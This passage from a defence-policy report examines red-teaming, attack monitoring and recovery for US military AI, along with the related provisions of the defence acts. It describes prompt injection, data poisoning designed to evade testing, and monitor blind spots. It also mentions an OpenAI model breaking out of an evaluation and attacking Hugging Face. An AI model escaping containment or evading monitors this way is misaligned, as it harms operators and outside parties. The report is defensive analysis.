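Conventional red-teaming has a longer record, and its results are not reassuring. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reviewed test reports and found that Pentagon testers had discovered mission-critical weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

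These tests are old and concern ordinary hacking, but they show that a red team is useful only if somebody acts on its report. That is a reason to worry about a programme that excludes defence.

The Pentagon has tried using crowds to test language models. In January 2025, its AI office announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested three popular models for military medicine, on tasks such as summarising doctors' notes, and had reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. A crowd can bring knowledge that security engineers lack. A nurse, for example, may recognise a dangerous summary that looks fine to a programmer. But the 800 findings are not all separate flaws, and the participants were looking for ways a model might fail patients rather than acting as an enemy trying to make it fail. Crowds are also hard to use on secret systems. In its answers on SABER, DARPA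 says that on-site work makes distributed teams difficult.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that should make such experiments routine, oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Two months earlier, DARPA had named it first among the organisations meant to take over SABER's methods. The armed services run the tests themselves, so testing didn't stop, but far fewer people remain to check whether the tests are adequate.

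Automation could make up for some of the lost labour. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It found nine genuine weaknesses, and 82 percent of its reports were valid. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that require a graphical interface.

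Models have improved since that test, so its figures probably understate what an agent can now do on an ordinary network. The test did not cover physical steps such as printing an adversarial patch or parking a truck under it. SABER ultimately aims for partial automation, in which an agent given a description of the target system would recommend which attack tools to use, and the red team would learn from the outcome.

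An automated attacker also needs strong containment, as the July breakout from an OpenAI evaluation showed. A penetration-testing agent that moved from a test range onto an operational network could do serious damage. Its operators should give it temporary passwords, block its access to every address outside the range and keep a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

### What a clean result leaves open

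A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a system is secure. If a red team runs the same attack 30 times in varied conditions and it never works, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 9.5 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent would take 299 consecutive failures, which is more runs than a week-long field experiment is likely to include.

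More runs don't reveal attacks that the team never thought of, so every red team's best result is only a lower limit on what a cleverer enemy could achieve, as the 12 broken defences against prompt injection showed. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, adds that AI is harder to test than ordinary software because nobody can comprehensively predict a system's outputs over many repetitions, and because small, sometimes undetectable changes to an input can alter those outputs. Testers therefore can't check a few typical cases and assume that everything in between is safe.

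Employing two red teams gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Let the teams work separately, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of weaknesses they find, with m found by both. If each team finds weaknesses independently of the other, the total number is about

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10, with four in common, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 18 different weaknesses, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones, which raises the number of shared findings (m) and lowers the estimate. If the two teams share hardly any findings, the owner should assume many more weaknesses remain undiscovered.

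An enemy can also design an attack that testing will not detect. The SABER solicitation gives the example of poisoned training data that makes a vehicle's perception worse in one environment while the vehicle "still [performs] well on test ranges". A red team that tested the vehicle only on those ranges would miss the flaw.

Even thorough test results soon go out of date, because they apply to one set of weights connected to particular sensors, data and software. Retraining can remove an old weakness and add a new one. A new collection of documents can contain a prompt injection that the tested collection did not. Results can also become outdated without any change to the system. When Russia began painting its trucks in stripes, any tests Ukraine had run on its drones' target detectors became out of date.

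### What "continuous" should mean

Continuous testing should mean retesting a system after any change that could void an old result, with the size of the test depending on the change. There are too few red teams to attack every system all day, and they would find little new in a system whose weights, data and surroundings stay the same.

- After every change to the weights, data, instructions or tools, software runs a standard set of attacks within hours. The set includes every attack that has ever worked against the system.
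- When a new model or sensor arrives, or the system gets a new task, people adapt the attacks to it. Fixed attacks alone would repeat the mistake of the old injection benchmarks.
- When the enemy adopts a new method, testers try it even if nothing in the system has changed.
- At longer intervals, a full team attacks the whole system in the field, with its crew trying to complete a mission.

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires a plan that states what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. It also requires support for returning to an earlier version if the current one does not work as intended, which lets a unit stop using a suspect model without losing the tool altogether.

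The pace of testing has to match the pace of replacement. Suppose a new model comes out every T days, units begin using it a days after its release, and a red team finishes testing it after d days. The share of its service during which nobody has the test result is

(d − a) / T,

or zero if the test finishes first, and never more than one. With a new model every 90 days, adoption on day 30 and a 60-day test, units would use each model for a third of its service without the result. A full exercise on SABER's nine-month timetable would finish long after the model had gone. Field exercises are therefore better at developing methods and exposing weaknesses that many models share, while approval of a particular model has to rest on quicker tests.

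### Thirty days against a full test

The 30-day rule for adopting new models in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy gives testers very little time. The strategy argues that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment". It also set up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by law, which could include much of what is in the test manuals. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, also favoured faster adoption.

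There is a serious security argument for deploying newer models quickly. A headquarters that waits keeps a model that is less resistant to prompt injection and that the enemy has had longer to study. Ordinary use also exposes some failures that no red team would think to look for.

These arguments are strongest for work such as drafting routine letters, where mistakes are easy to see and undo. They are weaker for a model that ranks targets, because people may notice a wrong answer only after the strike. The improvement in injection resistance is also an average across published tests, so it doesn't show whether the new version has lost an ability that a particular headquarters relies on. A vendor's safety tests also don't include the Pentagon's own databases and tools.

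Congress favoured more testing. Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defence act for 2026 deal with the security of AI systems, and Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to produce a common framework for doing so by June 2027. The new board can't waive that order because it is set by statute. But a model released in January 2026 could reach users in February, more than a year before the framework is due, and several successors could follow before then.

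Outside critics also want more testing. Kane and Chaudhry argue that general models need more scrutiny than earlier, narrow ones. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts at the operational test office reckless.

The two sides are easier to reconcile for a single task than for the Pentagon as a whole. Staff could start using a new model for unclassified summaries on day 30, after automated attacks and a short human test. The model would get access to secret documents later, and permission to use tools or rank targets only after a red team had attacked it in that role. The rule would still get the newest models to staff quickly, though ChatGPT's delayed arrival on GenAI.mil suggests that even the first step is ambitious.

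### NATO, Britain and China

America's allies have published principles and plans more often than results. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, which could draw on members' existing test centres. This would help smaller members that can't afford their own red team. But members would have to show one another their weaknesses, and a government that has just found a way to blind its own drones may be reluctant to disclose it.

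Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It makes those who develop and run military AI responsible for showing that a system is safe and secure throughout its life, which in principle includes retesting a model after it changes. The government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research the same month to study attacks on AI by hostile states. Neither the directive nor the announcement reports how a British military system performed under attack.

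China's armed forces publish even less about their tests, and the best public evidence of their concerns comes from Chinese military journals. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defence experts, many of whom doubted that their country's military AI was ready for war. They worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and whether the armed forces could test such systems properly. The articles suggest that China had a shortage similar to the one Bastian described in the United States in 2025, though they date from 2017 to 2022 and China may have made progress since.

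## Monitoring for attacks and recovering from them

Red teams find only some of a system's weaknesses, and an enemy may find others. An army therefore also has to detect attacks on systems in service and repair the damage, and detecting them is often harder than repairing the damage.

### What to watch

A fielded system provides six kinds of evidence. The table lists one attack that each kind can reveal and one that it can miss.

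| What to watch | An attack it can reveal | An attack it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | A truck in unfamiliar paint | A backdoor trigger that looks ordinary, such as a file path |
| Disagreement between sensors or models | A patch that hides a vehicle from the camera but not from the radar | A dummy tank with a metal frame and a radio |
| Query patterns | Model extraction through a network account | Queries to a captured drone |
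| File integrity | Edited or swapped weights | A backdoor already in the weights when the developer signed them |
| Agents' actions | An injected instruction to send documents to an outside address | An injected instruction to leave a unit out of a summary |
| Operators' reports | A detector that keeps ignoring trucks its crew can see | A false record that nobody has reason to doubt |

To monitor input statistics, software reduces each frame to a list of numbers, called features, that describe its contents. Engineers record the average μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each feature over many ordinary frames. For a new frame with features zₖ, the software calculates

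D = √( Σₖ ((zₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)² )

and raises an alarm if D is above a threshold. A striped truck may raise D, but so will the first snow of winter. A truck that fills only 1 percent of the frame may hardly change the features of the whole picture. The software then has to examine smaller areas separately, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm.

Counting a model's detections over time can reveal an attack that no single frame would. Suppose a drone patrol over a supply road normally reports 40 trucks an hour, and new camouflage hides a quarter of them. If trucks arrive independently, hourly counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of √40, or about 6, so a fall to 30 in one hour could be chance. Over 16 hours the patrol should report 640 trucks, with a standard deviation of about 25, and the camouflage would cause a shortfall of about 160, which is far too large to be chance.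 The enemy may simply have sent fewer trucks, though, so somebody has to compare the count with another source, such as radar.

Checking a model's hash when it loads confirms only that the file on the disk is correct. An intruder who controls the computer could later alter the copy in memory. Software can look for such changes by periodically giving the running model a few stored pictures and comparing its answers with those it gave originally, though this would miss most backdoors.

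Separate software should record an AI agent's actions, because an intruder who controls the agent could make it leave things out of its own log. Staff can also plant fake documents as traps. No legitimate task requires opening one, so an agent that does is worth investigating, and such alarms are rarely false. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) proposes a related use of "honey pots", which new defence AI institutes could prototype as part of their research on how AI systems misbehave.

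Operators' reports are the easiest evidence to collect and the only kind that can reveal a failure nobody thought to monitor. They depend on crews being able to recognise when an attack has caused a model to make errors. Section 1515 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to include AI in its cybersecurity training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

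### Ten attacked frames in a million

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces a million frames in just over nine hours. Suppose ten of a day's million frames show an attack. Analysts who check 1,000 frames at random each day have about a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the ten, so they would need about 100 days on average to find one.

An automatic detector can examine every frame. Suppose it catches 99 percent of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. It will give 9.9 true alarms a day and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false ones. If q is the share of frames under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

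dq / (dq + f(1 − q)) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. If an analyst needs 30 seconds for each alarm, checking them all takes 83 hours a day, which is work for 11 people on eight-hour shifts.

Improving the detection rate barely helps, since even a perfect rate would add only one more true alarm every ten days. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about one frame in 100,000 for half the alarms to be genuine.

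Two practical remedies are to require a signal from a second detector before raising an alarm and to monitor fewer frames. The next table assumes that the second detector is as good as the first and makes its errors independently. It also assumes that all ten attacks fall within the 10,000 frames that matter most, such as those that lead the model to recommend a target.

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
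|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all frames | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two detectors that must agree, all frames | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| One detector, 10,000 frames | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Two detectors that must agree, 10,000 frames | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

Both assumptions are optimistic. Snow or glare can upset two detectors at once, and if the second also raised a false alarm on a fifth of the frames where the first did, 2,000 false alarms a day would remain. Requiring both detectors to agree also misses any attack that only one of them can recognise. Monitoring fewer frames helps only if the attacks are concentrated in those frames. If the enemy spread its ten attacks evenly over the million frames, monitoring 10,000 frames would usually miss all ten.

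When an alarm is weak, the software could first check the same spot with radar and call an analyst only if the radar contradicts the camera. Weak alarms could then still be used without taking up too much of the analysts' time.

Nobody knows the real value of q. Engineers can measure the false alarm rate in peacetime, when nearly every alarm is false, and a red team can measure the detection rate by inserting attacks without warning the monitoring staff. But the number of genuine attacks depends on the enemy and may be zero for years. Staff who have seen only false alarms may well dismiss the first true alarm, so this is another reason to run unannounced exercises.

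### From the first alarm to a new model

Zhang and colleagues compare AI with the radio and radar equipment of the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices. They conclude that success depended on how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had defeated a device, removed it from the battlefield and issued a replacement. They expect both sides in a future war to suffer such failures often, and the side that reacts faster to gain an advantage.

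For AI, they roughly estimate that it would take days to weeks to develop software patches, countermeasures and new procedures, hours to distribute the software, and weeks to train people. They give no figure for how long it would take to notice the attack, which they say is highly variable and depends on "luck and spot check frequency" or on statistical alerts. The comparison with radar may be too optimistic here, since jamming is usually easier to notice than an attack that causes a model to make errors.

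A full recovery has seven steps.

1. Notice. An alarm, a crew's report or an unexplained miss starts the process.
2. Confirm. Analysts repeat the failure with the original frames or prompts, check the model's hash and look for an innocent cause, such as a dirty lens. They can do this only if the system kept its inputs.
3. Withdraw or restrict the model. A detector that overlooks striped trucks may still be useful for finding aircraft, so a commander may only need to stop one use of it.
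4. Fall back. The unit switches to a simpler controller, another model or manual work.
5. Retrain. Engineers collect and label examples of the attack and add them to the training data.
6. Test. They try the new version on the attack, on variations of it and on ordinary inputs, in case the repair has damaged something else.
7. Redistribute. Units install the new version and report that they have done so.

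A commander often has to restrict a model before anyone has confirmed an attack. If an alarm has probability p of being genuine, leaving an attacked model in use would cost H, and restricting it would cost K, then restricting is worthwhile when

pH > K.

With the single detector, p is about 0.001, so the possible harm must be about a thousand times the loss caused by the restriction to justify it. When two detectors agree, p is about 0.09, and the harm need only be about 11 times that loss. Better monitoring therefore lets a commander act sooner and saves analysts' time.

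According to Zhang and colleagues, updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once the attack is detected. That is plausible for a known paint pattern, but other attacks need a different repair. If an enemy poisoned the training data, retraining on the same data will reintroduce the weakness, and an older version of the model may contain it too. If an enemy stole the model's weights, updating the model will not undo the theft.

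After a prompt injection, staff must review the work it influenced as well as delete the malicious document and the agent's notes. If an assistant wrote 1,000 summaries a day and followed a planted instruction for 12 days, staff would have 12,000 summaries to check. Logs of which documents went into each summary could reduce that to a few dozen.

Noticing an attack can take longer than responding to it. Suppose an enemy changes its camouflage every 30 days, as Russia might with its striped trucks. If the army takes ten days to notice, seven to retrain and test the model, and one to distribute it, the camouflage works for 18 days out of 30. Halving the time to notice would save five days, halving the time to retrain and test would save three and a half, and distributing the model instantly would save only one.

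### Isolated networks and lost contact

RAND's estimate of hours for distributing software assumes that units can receive it. Isolation and lost communications can delay every step.

| Step | On an isolated network | In a unit without radio contact |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The vendor can't see attacks there | Drones can't report anything until they return |
| Confirm | Outside experts may lack clearance for the evidence | Headquarters can't see the original frames |
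| Withdraw or restrict | Local staff can act at once, but only if they know | The order doesn't arrive |
| Fall back | Few spare processors may be free for another model | Only equipment already with the unit is available |
| Retrain | Examples must reach the network where training takes place | The unit can't send its examples |
| Test | Testers need access to the network or a copy of it | The unit can't help with field trials or learn the results |
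| Redistribute | The new model waits for an import | The new model waits for a link, a courier or a landing |

Lost contact also distorts the evidence. If drones store their logs on board, headquarters sees only the logs of drones that came back. It would have good records of attacks that confuse drones but none of attacks that crash them. An unexplained rise in losses therefore deserves investigation even when the surviving logs look normal.

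A slow link can carry some evidence if the software selects carefully what to send. One minute of video at four megabits per second takes 40 minutes to send at 100 kilobits per second, while ten still pictures of 200 kilobytes each take less than three minutes. The pictures may be enough to show an analyst that a detector is missing a truck.

An army could withdraw a model from a unit that can't receive orders by letting the model's approval expire. The model might lose permission to select targets after 72 hours, for example, unless it received a signed renewal. An enemy could then disable target selection by jamming the unit for three days. Expiry suits dangerous functions better than navigation or reconnaissance, which the unit may need most when it is cut off.

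The size of the model largely determines how quickly a replacement can reach the field. A 6-megabyte target detector takes 48 seconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second link. A 400-gigabyte language model would take 37 days, so somebody has to carry it on a disk. During an update, some units will have the new model and others the old one, so headquarters needs an accurate list of which model each unit has.

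### AI agents as network guards

The American army wants AI agents to take over some monitoring of its computer networks, because its sensors produce more data than human analysts can follow. In August 2026 it requested proposals for Project Griffin, a pilot programme described in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). The agents would read the sensor data and respond to intruders automatically through existing security software such as Microsoft Defender.

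Brandon Pugh, the army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would work with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Earlier in the year, 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon rehearse thousands of simultaneous autonomous cyberattacks. If attacks come at that rate, a defence that needs a person to approve each response may be too slow.

Under the request, the system must distinguish real threats from false alarms and record everything it does. Administrators must be able to set confidence thresholds for different levels of response, stop pending high-level actions within seconds using a "master kill switch", and undo commands the agents have given.

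These controls limit the damage but don't eliminate it. Even if undoing a command reconnects a computer, the headquarters may still have gone an hour without it. Thresholds are also subject to the base-rate problem. An agent that disconnected a machine at every alarm from a 1 percent detector would do far more harm than most intruders, and an intruder who learned what triggers the agent could use it to shut down chosen machines.

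The army is worried that the agents themselves could be attacked. Wayne Sok, who manages its defensive cyber products, said that a group of vulnerable agents would make matters worse, because "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". He called the OpenAI model's attack on the AI company Hugging Face a reality check, and pointed out that nobody had intended it, whereas an enemy would be trying to cause harm. An agent that can disconnect computers is a valuable target, and intruders can attack it through the logs it reads.

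Sok also asked companies to keep costs down, since vendors charge for language models by the token. Suppose a network produces 100 million log entries a day, each 50 tokens long, and the model costs $1 per million tokens. Reading every entry would cost $5,000 a day. A simple program that passed on only 1 percent of entries would reduce this to $50, but an intruder could then hide an attack from the agent by fooling that program alone.

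The project attracted more than 100 submissions. The army narrowed the field to ten companies and then to two, which it planned to announce in mid-October, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

Army Cyber Command, which will run the finished system, is also building its own agents. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people under a colonel. The task force began with a few roles, such as data engineer, and by October had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. People check their work and retrain them, and over time let them operate inside the army's part of the Pentagon network.

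Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of its agents "have strayed to this point". He credited tight limits on what they may do, which the command plans to loosen gradually as the agents learn. That approach is sensible, but his statement is weak evidence of security. He didn't say how many agents were running or for how many hours, and their own conduct doesn't show whether they would resist an intruder trying to manipulate them.

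Eubank also said that the command treats each agent like a human operator. This is a good rule for permissions, since few operators can change everything on a network. It is a less reliable guide to how agents fail, because the same attack may work on every agent built on one model. A monitor that checks the agents' actions should therefore use a different method, such as fixed rules about which commands each agent may give, and not rely on the untrusted text the agents read.

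### Duties under the 2026 defence act

Congress made monitoring a legal duty in December 2025, though in general terms. The text of the law, in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days, or until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all its AI. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and require training that helps staff identify weaknesses specific to AI. It must also cover a list of threats:

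- malicious code in stored model files, and tampering with models;
- data leaks and model extraction;
- prompt injection and jailbreaks;
- attacks through suppliers.

The list omits evasion. It is only a minimum, so the Pentagon could add evasion methods such as painted trucks and adversarial patches. But a policy limited to the listed items would concentrate on computers and cover little of what an enemy can do in front of a camera.

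Section 1512 also required a review of the Pentagon's existing practices and a report to the armed services committees of both houses by 31 August 2026. The report must identify security gaps, assess the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, and consider commercial tools for protecting AI systems while they run. About three weeks before the deadline, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, noted that the Pentagon had not yet submitted the report.

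Neither the policy nor the report appears to have been published by early December. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish either one, so it may still have met its deadlines. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy covers evasion or whether the review found any meaningful monitoring.

A separate provision for contractors, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering poisoned data, tampering, theft and insider threats. The framework must include continuous monitoring, procedures for reporting incidents and an evaluation of commercial monitoring platforms. For the most capable AI systems, contractors will need protection similar to that of national security systems.

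The Pentagon must write these requirements into its purchasing rules, but it must also weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. The section required only a progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026.

### Contractor certification on hold

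Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to base its AI framework, as far as possible, on existing cybersecurity rules, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). This programme sets security levels for defence contractors and checks whether they meet them. Its second phase would have required many contractors to be certified by outside assessors, starting on 10 November 2026.

On 13 July the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its cybersecurity certification programme, CMMC. Government research had suggested that the phase would drive many companies out of the defence industry, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) reports that self-assessments continue, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) adds that the government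 will assess some contractors itself.

A task force had until mid-September to recommend reforms. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 industry responses, over half of which supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The AI framework is therefore supposed to extend a programme whose future form is undecided.

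The suspension probably makes little immediate difference to attacks on AI models. The existing rules protect sensitive information on contractors' networks, which makes it harder to steal weights or alter a dataset, but they don't keep out data poisoned earlier. The suspension does weaken verification, because a company that assesses itself may overlook a weakness that an outsider would find, or have a commercial reason not to look hard.

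Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has said the programme should become more dynamic and rely less on assessments at a single point in time. That would suit AI, since a contractor may change its model several times between inspections. But continuous monitoring also costs money, and the cost to small companies was one of the main complaints about the suspended phase.

### A register of AI incidents

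A proposal in the defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon collect reports of AI failures and weaknesses from all its branches and contractors. The text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, from May 2026, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system

- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
- operates outside its approved limits;
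- performs much worse in real or realistic conditions; or
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The definition doesn't require anyone to show that an enemy was involved. This is a strength, because a crew whose detector ignores a truck usually can't tell an attack from an error, and a rule that covered only attacks would leave most early signs unreported. The last item also covers near misses. A separate definition covers exploitable weaknesses that have not yet caused an incident.

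For certain incidents and weaknesses, the bill would require the Pentagon to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that the measures were in place before it continued to use the system. The bill would also protect soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who report problems in good faith from retaliation. Without such protection, a contractor might hesitate to report a fault for fear of losing the contract.

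The requirement to confirm repairs before further use could be hard to accept in war, when a unit may prefer a flawed detector to none. The same bill would create a framework for deploying new AI systems within 30 days of their public release, with continuous monitoring and a registry of each system's versions and security status. The registry would show which systems still run a faulty version. Another section would extend an existing demonstration of near-real-time monitoring to September 2028 and add at least three weapon platforms to it.

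The news site MeriTalk reported that the House committee approved the bill with the reporting programme in it. By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In December the bill was still before Congress, and the incident register remained a proposal. A text dated 8 December (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*) includes a pilot programme for automated tools that check the data security of AI systems.

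Senators from both parties have introduced a separate bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Under the House proposal, the Pentagon would give Congress an unclassified count of reported incidents and weaknesses each year from 2027 to 2031. The count would leave out attacks that nobody noticed and would not separate the rest from ordinary errors. It would still give engineers a first rough idea of how often military AI fails in service, which they need to set the threshold of any alarm.
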